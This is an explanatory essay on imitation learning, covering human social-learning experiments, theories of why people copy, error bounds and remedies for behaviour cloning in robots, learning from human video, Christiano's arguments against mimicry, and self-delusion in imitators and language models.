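People mostly learn from others whose tastes are neither identical to their own nor opposite. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, studied this situation with an online game in which groups of four searched an ocean for salt. Each player had a separate grid of 121 tiles and 14 clicks per round. Rich tiles were close together and in roughly the same region for all four players, with a correlation of about 0.6 between grids. But each player's best tile was in a different place, so copying someone else's best find exactly would usually not lead a player to her own best tile.

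Players could see everyone's choices and results, which makes the problem easier than Collette's or Najar's. People seem well equipped to use other people's results when they can see them. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responds to an unexpected reward whether it goes to oneself or to someone else.

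In the first experiment, which had 128 players, when one player found a high reward, the others became more likely to click on the same tile, and the effect on the tiles next to it was about twice as large. Value shaping can explain the first effect but not the second. Witt's team explained both with a model they call social generalization. In this model, a learner uses every result, her own or another player's, to estimate the value of that tile and the tiles around it, but she treats other people's results as noisier. In a calculation of this kind, her own results, which have almost no noise, move her estimate for a tile nearly all the way to the observed value, while a result whose noise is as large as her initial uncertainty about the tile moves it only halfway.

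The model described players best in the first experiment and in the group rounds of another with 132 people. Those people also played rounds alone, where they scored lower. When the researchers cut the correlation between grids to 0.1 for a further 156 people, a model that ignored the other players described them best. People had therefore adjusted to how useful the other players were, although the researchers had helped by showing them example grids before they started. In the first experiment, people also gave other players' results less weight than was best. The strategies that won in simulations, after competing over 500 generations, gave those results considerably more weight than real players did.

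Value shaping is a special case of this model. The two make the same predictions if everyone's rewards are the same and one option gives no information about neighbouring options. Social generalization is cruder than inverse RL in that it applies the same discount to everyone. A learner using it knows that the cook's taste may differ from hers, but not that he likes salt. Witt's team did not test what people do when rewards are opposed, which is when knowing another person's tastes would help most.

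### Copying the act or the aim

The apprentice has to adjust for more than differences in taste. When she fetches a stool, she has the same goal as the cook but reaches it in another way. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty examined when people copy an action and when they work out its goal, in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (2019, published in *Neuron* in 2020).

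Participants watched another player choose between slot machines that displayed their odds of giving green, blue or red tokens. Only one colour was worth anything at a time. The other player knew which, and participants had to infer it. One machine was out of use on every trial, which let the researchers distinguish copying the other player's choices from inferring the valuable colour. Suppose green is valuable and the machine most likely to give green is out of use, so the other player takes the next best, on the left. If the greenest machine is working again on the participant's turn, an imitator will still go left, while someone who has realised that green is valuable will choose the greenest machine.

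People both imitated and emulated. In the first group of 30, the other player's recent actions and the colour his choices implied each helped to predict what participants did. The same was true in a second group of 30, for whom the researchers had registered their methods in advance. A model that used only imitation reproduced the effect of the other player's actions, and a model that used only emulation reproduced the effect of the implied colour. The best model combined the two and continually adjusted the balance, relying more on emulation when emulation's predictions were more reliable. In the first group, it correctly predicted 76.5% of choices by people whose data the researchers had not used to fit it.

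The experiment varied two things that should affect how reliable each strategy is. If the valuable colour keeps changing, the other player's recent actions soon become a poor guide, which favours emulation. If the machines' odds are nearly even, it is hard to tell which colour he wants, which favours imitation. A similar trade-off may explain why a cook works out what the pot is for but soaks cassava exactly as her mother did, since she can see the purpose of the pot but not of the soaking.

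An older model puts act, aim and the learner's own preferences into a single formula. In 2009, Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, proposed that a learner scores each possible action in three ways and adds up the results:

> total = λ_B × own preference + λ_E × observed effect + λ_I × inferred intention

The three weights, on own preference, observed effect and inferred intention, sum to 1. In the simulations, own preference means saving effort. Observed effect means reaching the same end state as quickly as possible. Inferred intention means doing what the demonstrator most probably meant to do, which can include using a particular method when an easier one was available.

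An infant who has watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead can copy her or use a hand. Using a hand is easier, so it scores 1 for the infant's own preference and the head scores 0. Both methods light the lamp, so both score 1 for effect. If the adult's hands were free, she seems to have meant to use her head, so the head scores 1 for intention and the hand scores 0. With weights of 0.2 for preference, 0.3 for effect and 0.5 for intention, the head wins by 0.8 to 0.5. If the weights for preference and intention are swapped, the hand wins by the same margin. If the adult's hands were occupied, her choice of method gives no evidence of her intention, and the infant uses a hand under either set of weights.

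The same formula reproduced the contrast between children and chimpanzees with the transparent puzzle box, once Lopes's team gave children a larger weight on intention. With the opaque box, the weights made no difference, because a learner who can't see inside doesn't know that one of the steps is useless.

The model leaves open the hardest question, which is why children should want to copy actions that appear to do nothing. Lopes's team acknowledge that they did not explain this, and they set the model's weights by hand. Its success with the lamp experiment is also weaker evidence than it was in 2009, since later attempts to repeat that experiment with infants have had mixed results. The model makes the testable prediction that as a demonstrator becomes more engaging, a child facing a dull task should go from doing nothing, to getting the result in the easiest way, to copying the method.

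### Does copying rest on reward?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, claims that people imitate because they want to. In his view, watching somebody act teaches a person what to expect, but she copies the action only if some part of it appeals to her. This would explain why a teenager picks up her friends' slang and not her parents', though she hears both every day. He contrasts this with the pretraining of language models, where learning to predict what people write is the same thing as learning to write it.

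The reward could be the satisfaction of resembling someone the learner admires, rather than money or food. Byrnes's claim is therefore stronger than the claim that people copy when it brings them other rewards, for which there is already good evidence. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people, in which participants changed how they learned from others according to the rewards they had experienced. In the paper's simulations, this kind of learning produced familiar habits such as copying the majority or successful people. But a person who copies her neighbour because it has earned her points might have no interest in copying for its own sake.

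Songbirds offer a better test because they copy without being given a reward. A young male zebra finch hears an adult's song, then practises for weeks until his own babbling resembles it. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in adult finches as they sang, sometimes playing a noise over one syllable. Dopamine is a chemical that, in many animals, signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected. The birds got no food for singing, but the neurons fired less when the noise spoiled the syllable and more when that often-spoiled syllable came out clean, as they would for a missed or unexpected reward.

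Jonathan Kasdin, Gadagkar and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a study of young finches still learning to sing. Dopamine rose after a bird sang a syllable closer to his eventual adult version than his recent attempts had been, and fell after one further from it. These signals also predicted how the song would change. So the finch appears to learn an imitation by reinforcement, with the song of the adult he copies as the target and dopamine signalling how close each attempt came. This resembles language-model training that rewards the model for guessing the next word of a human text.

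This fits Byrnes's view well, with two reservations. Kasdin's team compared each attempt with the song the bird ended up with, which only indirectly measures how well it matched his tutor's song. More importantly, song is unusually easy to score. A finch can hear both his own voice and his tutor's and compare them, whereas a baby who smiles at her mother cannot see her own face, so she needs some other way to tell whether she has matched the smile before her brain can reward the match.

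Cecilia Heyes's associative account addresses that difficulty. Once a baby has learned to link the sight of a smile with the act of smiling, the sight alone can set off the movement. The baby doesn't need to judge whether the two smiles are alike, or want them to be. Learning something new, such as a dance, means stringing familiar links together in a new order. On this account people can copy without a motive, and sometimes they seem to, as when adults in conversation pick up each other's gestures without noticing. *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?* reports a well-replicated finding that people start a movement faster while watching a similar one than while watching a different one.

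That last result is hard to explain by any desire, since it depends on a slight difference in speed. But the people in such experiments had already agreed to move. A link from sight to movement can make an action faster or more likely without determining whether anyone performs it, and people don't perform most of the actions they see.

Collette's results are harder to explain by association alone. A learner who was only drawn to what she had watched would have followed the dissimilar player to the wrong machine, but participants usually didn't. Their own preferences determined how they used what they had seen, as Byrnes would expect.

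Najar's results support Byrnes less specifically than the paper's title implies by calling other people's actions a "pseudo-reward". The researchers point out that in a task with only one step, adding a bonus to an action's reward, raising the action's value and directly strengthening the tendency to choose it all have the same effect. The last of these could happen without anything we would call a reward. Najar's participants also saw only which symbol the other player had picked, never a movement, so the experiments don't test whether seeing a movement triggers the same movement, as Heyes proposes.

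Byrnes and Heyes mostly explain different things. Heyes's theory covers how seeing a movement becomes the ability to make it, while Byrnes's covers why a person uses that ability on one occasion and not another. They conflict over unconscious mimicry, because Byrnes would have to find a reward that the person is unaware of, and Heyes doesn't need one. They could both be right about children who copy useless steps, because Heyes's links between seeing and doing don't explain why children are so much keener to copy than apes are. Researchers don't yet know whether children inherit that enthusiasm or acquire it because adults smile and praise them when they copy, but in either case something like reward would drive the copying.

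## When is copying an expert's actions enough?

People adjust what they copy to suit their own goals, but behaviour cloning has no step for doing this. Cloning should therefore work best when the learner has the same body and task as the expert and only needs to do what the expert did. Even then, a policy that nearly always picks the expert's action can perform very badly.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, and the program kept falling off it. Training on more laps did not help, because the player's laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. Once the kart had drifted a little, the program's view of the track was unlike any in its examples, so it steered badly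 and drifted further, a problem researchers call compounding error.

The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because its training data had no examples of what to do there.

### How small mistakes add up

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad compounding error can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for every step off the track). The learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the steps, in the situations that the expert meets.

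1. Until its first mistake, the learner meets the same situations as the expert. Its chance of making that first mistake at a given step is therefore no more than its error rate at that step.
2. Adding up the T steps, its chance of making any mistake at all is at most εT.
3. After a mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went. At worst it pays 1 for every step that remains, which is at most T.
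4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the learner has up to a 10% chance of making a mistake and can lose up to 100 as a result, so the bound on its average loss is 10. It reaches this bound if it makes all its errors at the first step, with probability 0.1, and can never recover. A program that labels 100 photographs with the same error rate would make only 0.1 mistakes on average, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next.

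### Letting the expert correct the learner

Ross and his colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". An ordinary clone acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The developers add these answers to the original examples, retrain the clone on all of them and repeat. In the kart game, after 15 rounds of training, the clone never fell off the track.

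To see why this helps, imagine that the learner acts for a while and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Handing over one step later adds at most εu on average, where ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes, so the extra cost is at most:

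> uTε

If u is 1, the bound for the earlier example is 0.1 instead of 10. This depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If recovery takes a few steps and u is 5, the bound is 0.5. If one slip ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back up to 10. Recovery was easy in the kart game because it put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. The comparison also assumes that ε is equally small in both cases, but an expert may be harder to copy in the messy situations a learner gets into.

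Robot developers still use DAgger. In *DreamVLA* (2026), a simulated humanoid learned four tasks from an expert controller. The paper's matched comparison separates the effect of corrections from that of more data.

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert runs | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 expert runs | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 800 runs, including three rounds of DAgger | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

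Four times as many expert runs made almost no difference, whereas corrections made two impossible tasks possible.

Corrections can also build on one another. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot first learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket from recordings of people. Its average progress through the tasks rose from 7% to 51% after one round of corrections and to 80% after a second. Each round let the robot get further, so people could correct mistakes it made later in the task. Some of the gain probably came from data from the robot's own body, since a policy trained only on the corrected robot runs reached 73%. In *Recova* (2026), people had to take over in seven of eight attempts to draw a mahjong tile in the first round, and in none of seven in the fourth.

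### Can demonstrations alone be enough?

DAgger needs an expert who is available while the learner practises. Language models mostly learn from text whose writers are unavailable. For example, when a model starts a sentence badly, nobody can ask the person who wrote an old recipe how to finish it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that under some conditions the expert's absence doesn't matter, and that cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer.

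The classical bound starts from a given error rate per step. Foster and his colleagues looked instead at the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Suppose actions are discrete, like tokens or button presses, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner's and expert's runs are then the same until the first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. If R is the most reward a run can bring, the learner loses at most R times this chance.

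The remaining problem is to keep that chance small, which is where log loss, the usual behaviour-cloning objective, comes in. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so training with log loss makes the learner more likely to reproduce whole demonstrations from beginning to end. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is:

> reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. T doesn't appear in the bound, so with a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner loses at most 1.4% of R whether a run lasts 100 steps or 100,000.

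This relies on several assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. It must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because log |Π| would grow with T if it learned a separate rule for each step. R must stay fixed as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than T². An expert who varies their actions is harder to copy, and four times as many demonstrations may then only halve the loss.

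Foster's team tested clones of agents trained by RL. The clones fell further behind the expert on longer runs when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, but not in an Atari game or a simulated walking task. However, longer bracket sequences also seemed to need a more complicated expert, which would make |Π| larger.

The team also proved that under these assumptions no method can do better for every set of policies, even one that uses corrections. This seems to conflict with how much DAgger improved robots. One explanation is that robots often can't represent the expert's policy exactly. Foster's team gave an example in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but the correction after a bad first move is easy, so a learner with access to corrections doesn't need to copy the first move. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Does On-Policy Interaction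 Help?* that corrections can also help a learner that can't represent what the expert does but can represent how much reward the expert would expect. A second explanation is that robots' actions aren't discrete.

### When actions are continuous

If an expert turns a steering wheel by 12.3 degrees, a good clone might turn it by 12.3001. It has then departed from the expert at the first step, so a bound based on the chance of departing is useless. The clone's performance depends on whether this tiny gap then shrinks or grows.

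Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance dies away both when the expert is in control and when nothing is. For some of these systems, every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy has a worst-case error that grows like 1.05^T until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that multiplies a small error by about 130.

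The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In a simplified version, the learner starts slightly off course, and at each step one system multiplies this offset by 1.05 while the other multiplies it by −1.05, which flips it to the opposite side. The expert is never off course, so the demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. A correction that cancels the offset in the first system makes it 2.1 times as large in the second. With no correction, the offset grows by 5% per step in both. Under any smooth rule the learner follows near the expert's path, the offset grows in at least one of the systems.

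In that simplified version the offset would grow anyway, but in the full version both systems settle down if left alone, and copying the expert makes one of them unstable. When Simchowitz's team simulated the full version, random actions did better than every policy they trained. The ordinary clone also got worse at the task during training, even as its predictions of the expert's actions improved.

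Systems that are unstable to begin with can be worse still. For some of them, if the learner has only demonstrations, its error can double at every step whatever method it uses. An error of 0.001 would then reach 1 in about ten steps.

These are worst cases, and the walking task in Foster's experiments had continuous actions too, yet its clones didn't get worse with length. The different results depend on the following conditions:

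| Actions | What the learner has | Main conditions | Worst-case growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Demonstrations | Fixed error rate per step | T² |
| Discrete | Demonstrations and corrections | Expert can recover quickly | T |
| Discrete | Demonstrations, with log loss | Learner can represent a deterministic expert, shares parameters across steps, total reward is bounded | None |
| Continuous | Demonstrations | Stable but unknown system, smooth and simple policy, narrow demonstrations | Exponential |
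| Continuous | Demonstrations | Unstable and unknown system, narrow demonstrations | Exponential for any method |

Collecting more varied demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz's team proved that plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough and the expert can steady the system. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, recommend adding noise to some of the expert's runs so that the recordings include recoveries from small deviations.

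Another way is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Zhang's team showed that this keeps the learner steady if the system is stable when left alone and the chunks are long enough. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) analyses a case in which error can grow like 2^T over T steps, and finds that chunks of k actions reduce this to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For 12 steps and chunks of four, that is 125 instead of 4,096. But a policy that chooses one action at a time from an observation a few steps old does equally well, so the benefit seems to come from using older observations rather than making fewer decisions.

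The problem also occurs in practice. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), plain cloning of one action at a time succeeded in an average of 0.5% of attempts across 51 robot tasks. The best of five improved versions reached 9.8%, and the researchers focused instead on policies that predict sequences of actions.

A robot's hardware settings also matter. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) reports that the same copying errors can grow more when the controller that moves the joints is stiff and poorly damped. An engineer who chooses settings by comparing copying errors could therefore pick the wrong ones.

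### Copying the wrong cause

A clone can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving models trained on the same demonstrations. One is given images of the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so when it controls the car it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

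This mistake is easy to miss because it barely raises the error rate. Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 steps and the driver brakes once, for 50 of them. The rule "brake if the light was on" is wrong only at the two steps where the driver starts and stops braking, so it is right 99.8% of the time. With enough demonstrations, log loss should penalise the rule, but only a few moments in each drive provide evidence against it.

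De Haan's team tested this by showing clones the expert's previous action in five simple control tasks and video games. These clones needed many more demonstrations to match clones without this information, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information improved predictions of the expert's moves but made the clone play worse. The team also cited an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

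The team trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the right subset. In the two simplest tasks, they found it within tens of runs by comparing the total rewards earned by versions of the network that used different subsets. Asking the expert about situations where the versions disagreed also worked in those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the Atari games. The more successful method used reward, so it went beyond pure imitation.

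Larger models and datasets haven't removed the problem. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test where robots packed a fast-food order. Every training demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight to the fries. They had apparently learned that one remaining burger meant the first step was finished. *CofactVLA* (2026) reports a related failure, in which such models ignore the instruction and respond to prominent objects or familiar layouts.

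### What the theory settles

This theory mostly addresses whether a learner can match an expert whom it could in principle copy perfectly. With discrete actions it can, given enough demonstrations, and the length of the task need not make this harder. With continuous actions, it may also need demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes, or an expert who will correct it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that imitation learning isn't generally meant to do better than the expert.

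Language models meet some of the favourable conditions, since tokens are discrete and the same network produces all of them. But the people who wrote the training text vary in what they would write next, and probably no network can represent all of them exactly. When a network can't, errors can again grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that this growth is avoidable in principle, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it.

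The same difficulty is more obvious for a robot whose body or senses differ from the expert's. The robot is bound to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that it has to act in its environment to find out which ones are serious.

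## What if the learner cannot do or see what the expert can?

The apprentice cannot copy the cook exactly, however often she watches him. She is shorter than the cook and slower with a knife, and when he reaches for the salt, she doesn't know what he has just tasted. Machines that copy people can also differ from them in body, ability and knowledge.

### Different bodies

Psychologists call the problem of turning a seen movement into one's own the correspondence problem. It is easy to solve for a hand signal, since a person can look at her own fingers and adjust them until they match someone else's. A smile is harder because a baby can't see her own face, though it has the same parts as her mother's. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has no movement that matches a five-fingered grasp, so even a perfect record of the human's finger movements wouldn't specify how the gripper should move.

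Emulation avoids most of the problem because the learner compares objects instead of bodies. If the cook moves a pot from the shelf to the stove, the apprentice can see where it ended up and check that hers is in the same place. She still has to find her own way to move the pot, which is often the hard part for a robot.

Robot developers would like to solve this problem because human video is plentiful and robot demonstrations are expensive. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to use video that contains no robot commands. Some developers reconstruct the hand in three dimensions and convert its path into robot movements. Others track points or objects in the flat image. Others train a model to predict the next frames, on the theory that it will learn something about which actions cause which changes. The fourth approach is to train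 a model to produce its own code for actions. Given two frames, the model must find a code that lets it rebuild the second frame from the first, but the code must be so short that it has room for little more than what changed.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) took the first approach with 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand, and the team calculated which joint angles would put a robot hand into a similar pose. Models then learned to predict wrist movements and joint angles from the picture and an instruction. The team trained the models further on robot demonstrations of tasks such as rolling up a shirt and using a syringe. Models that had started with 1,000 hours of human video then scored an average of 0.30 out of 1 for task completion, while those that had started with 20,000 hours scored 0.71.

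The robots also needed some data recorded on robots. Zheng's team collected 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. A model trained on this data and the large video collection folded a shirt in 88% of attempts after a single robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models that lacked either dataset failed. A year earlier, *EgoVLA* (2025) also reported that its model could not control a robot without a moderate amount of robot data.

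A robot may also need broad experience before it can learn from human video. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) gave a robot model three to five hours of human video for each of four tasks. In one task, the robot had already learned to put eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed eggs being sorted by colour. The robot sorted 78% of eggs correctly with the videos, compared with 57% without them. Its success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%. But when the team started from a model with little or no robot pretraining, the videos did not help. Infants who have never used a cane seem to have similar difficulty learning from an adult who uses one.

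Kareer's team left one part of the correspondence problem unsolved. They found it hard to estimate from video how far open a person's hand was, so the robot learned from robot data alone when to close its gripper.

Fingers were also a difficulty in *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting where the robot's wrist should go fell by 9.6% to 20.2%, depending on the model and robot, but predictions of finger positions and wrist rotation did not consistently improve. Yuan's team suspect that this is because human and robot bodies differ and the hand tracking contains mistakes.

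Zheng's robots did benefit from information about fingers, since a version that learned only wrist movements handled tongs and cards badly. Zheng's team had over ten times as much video as Yuan's, which may explain the difference. How the hand is described may also matter. When Zheng's team described it by fingertip positions, as Yuan's did, small errors turned into impossible joint angles and the robot lost its grip.

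Some recent methods come closer to emulation. *Ego2X* (2026) describes a system that identifies where a person's hand touches an object, then has robots with different bodies make the corresponding contacts. A hand path that is off by a centimetre may look right but miss a handle. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains that the object's motion and contact points constrain the robot's movement in ways that the hand's path can't.

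Human video can be a good starting point for training robots, even though their bodies differ from ours. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that it can work better for pretraining than the same amount of robot data, because it shows more kinds of objects and places, and that a smaller amount of robot data can correct for the difference in body afterwards. Developers are now using far more human video. According to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model called Dyna-2 learned from a million hours of it. Others are trying to use very little. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes robots that learned tasks such as serving bread and turning a crank from 30 minutes of human video per task, with no robot demonstrations.

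### When the expert is more capable

Suppose the cook carries a full stockpot from the stove to the table. The apprentice is strong enough to lift it but not to carry it that far. If she copies his first few steps, she will drop it halfway. She would do better to ladle the soup into bowls at the stove, which he never does.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a simpler case in Arbital's *Against mimicry* to argue that this is a basic flaw in imitation. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the blocks over the other 5% of the time. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over the same way she does.

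We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But by many natural measures of similarity, its best imitation of her is to fail every time:

- If the score is the chance of doing the same thing as the person, always failing scores 5%. Always stacking slowly scores 0%, because she never does it.
- If the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, always failing gives log(1/0.05), or about 3. Any policy that sometimes stacks slowly gives infinity, because it does something to which her behaviour assigns a probability of zero.
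- If a judge has to tell the two apart, a slow stack gives the robot away immediately.

Behaviour cloning does no better, because the demonstrations don't include slow stacking. A clone would probably copy her quick movements and knock the pile over.

A better measure of similarity might score the robot on the finished tower, so that a slow success would be closer to a quick success than a collapse would be. That is emulation, and somebody has to tell the robot that the tower matters and the time doesn't. Researchers could use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer this from the demonstrations, but a person who always builds quickly and well gives no evidence about how much speed she would give up for a steadier tower. Christiano thought it sensible to fall back on maximising an inferred goal or a rater's score, but he wanted to avoid the dangers of maximisation if he could.

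Another solution is for people to give demonstrations through the machine's own body. Zheng's team did this in their final stage of training, when people operated the robots remotely. Someone who controls a slow robot has to stack slowly, so the robot gets an example it can follow. Remote control is difficult for some tasks, and Christiano suggested that one AI system could help the person with basic movements while another learned from the two together. Demonstrating through the robot's body works around its lack of speed but not any lack of judgement. If the person steadies a tower because she sees it start to lean, a robot that can't see the lean still won't know when to act.

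Christiano proposed more generally, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, that the expert should look for a way of doing the task that the machine can copy. He described this as a game in which Hugh, a person, and Arthur, an AI system, both attempt the task, and Eva, another AI system, guesses who made each attempt. Hugh must always succeed, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh.

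With the blocks, Eva would soon notice that every collapse is Arthur's and every three-second tower is Hugh's, so Hugh would slow down. Arthur could then pass for Hugh by building a slow tower, but no longer by failing. If the game works, both end up stacking the blocks in ten seconds, although nobody told Arthur that the aim was to build a tower.

The game can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Hugh can't teach him to cross a room, though either could do it alone. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, which could be harder than the task itself. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests that Eva could choose her test before Hugh gives his demonstration. He could then inspect it and would have only that one test to pass. Christiano thought Arthur would need a further process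 to go beyond the abilities he and Hugh shared, and was unsure how often it would work.

His argument is strongest when the learner is far behind the expert in some respect and the training objective gives no credit for coming close. It doesn't show that a weaker imitator will always do badly. If the robot could stack the blocks in four seconds, most engineers would count that as a good copy. But the demonstration doesn't specify which of its features matter, so the engineers would be relying on their own judgment.

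### When the expert knows more

A cook adds salt when he tastes the soup and finds it bland. An apprentice who can't taste it might copy him by adding salt on some days and not on others. She would make a worse mistake if she concluded, because she had added salt, that the soup must have been bland.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed how an imitator can make this mistake. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The imitator has learned from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

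The imitator now has to choose a box itself. In the recordings, the expert opened each box half the time, so the imitator picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. It then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, using what it learned about the expert:

> P(prize in 1 | expert picks 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would pick box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2, respectively. The calculation is correct for the expert, whose choice reveals where the prize is. But the imitator applies it to its own random choice, so it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picks, though the true probability is still one half.

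Ortega's team call this a self-delusion. To prevent it, the imitator should treat its own choice as an intervention, meaning something it brought about itself without knowing where the prize was. A random choice is just as likely wherever the prize is, so the 1 and the 0 both become ½:

> P(prize in 1 | imitator picks 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

This doesn't help it find the prize on the first attempt, but does let it learn from the result. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2. The deluded imitator had given zero probability to finding a frog in box 1.

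An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's can become more confident in a bad choice each time it fails. Ortega's team simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator plays machine 3 and loses, it should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third of what they were, because a loss is three times as likely if another machine is the best. But if it treats its own play as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best. The odds therefore double after a loss.

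In two of three simulated runs, this imitator settled on the wrong machine. In one of those two, it played the same machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. When it treated its plays as interventions instead, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the result is likely.

Training a real system to make this distinction is harder. In the team's method, the imitator acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done in its place. This resembles DAgger but serves another purpose. DAgger matters less as a clone gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias here remains however large the model is and however many recordings it has. Foster's guarantee for learning from demonstrations alone doesn't apply, because the learner can't represent a policy that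 depends on something it can't see.

The problem mostly goes away if the learner can work out the hidden fact from what it observes. If the box with the prize rattled, for example, the imitator would not need to guess.

### Language models that assert what they do not know

A biographer usually knows where their subject was born. A language model trained on the biography may not have that information, but it learns that "She was born in" is followed by the name of a place. Writers who don't know the place rarely begin that sentence, so the model learns to name one as confidently as the biographer did, even when it has no grounds for its choice.

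The model can then mistake its own guess for evidence, as the imitator did with the boxes. If it guesses Lyon, it may go on to describe the person's childhood there, because in its training text the word "Lyon" at that point was good evidence that the person came from Lyon. Ortega's team argue that a model should treat words it wrote itself as interventions and words from the user as evidence. They warn that if developers add a model's output to its training data, the model will learn to confirm its own mistakes.

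Treating the model's words as interventions would stop it from building on the guess, but not from guessing. It is also unclear how much of what people call hallucination, in which a model fluently states falsehoods, comes from self-delusion. For language models, Ortega's team offered a mathematical argument and an imagined conversation with a fast-food assistant, but no experiment. They expected the effect to be small when the prompt gives the model plenty of information about what it needs to know.

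Fine-tuning can encourage guessing. If a person writes a correct answer that the model hasn't learned, the model is trained to say something it has no basis for. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it. It learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes about things it had learned before. The experiment used an older model, but the lesson is the same as in Christiano's example, that an expert's correct demonstration can be wrong for the learner.

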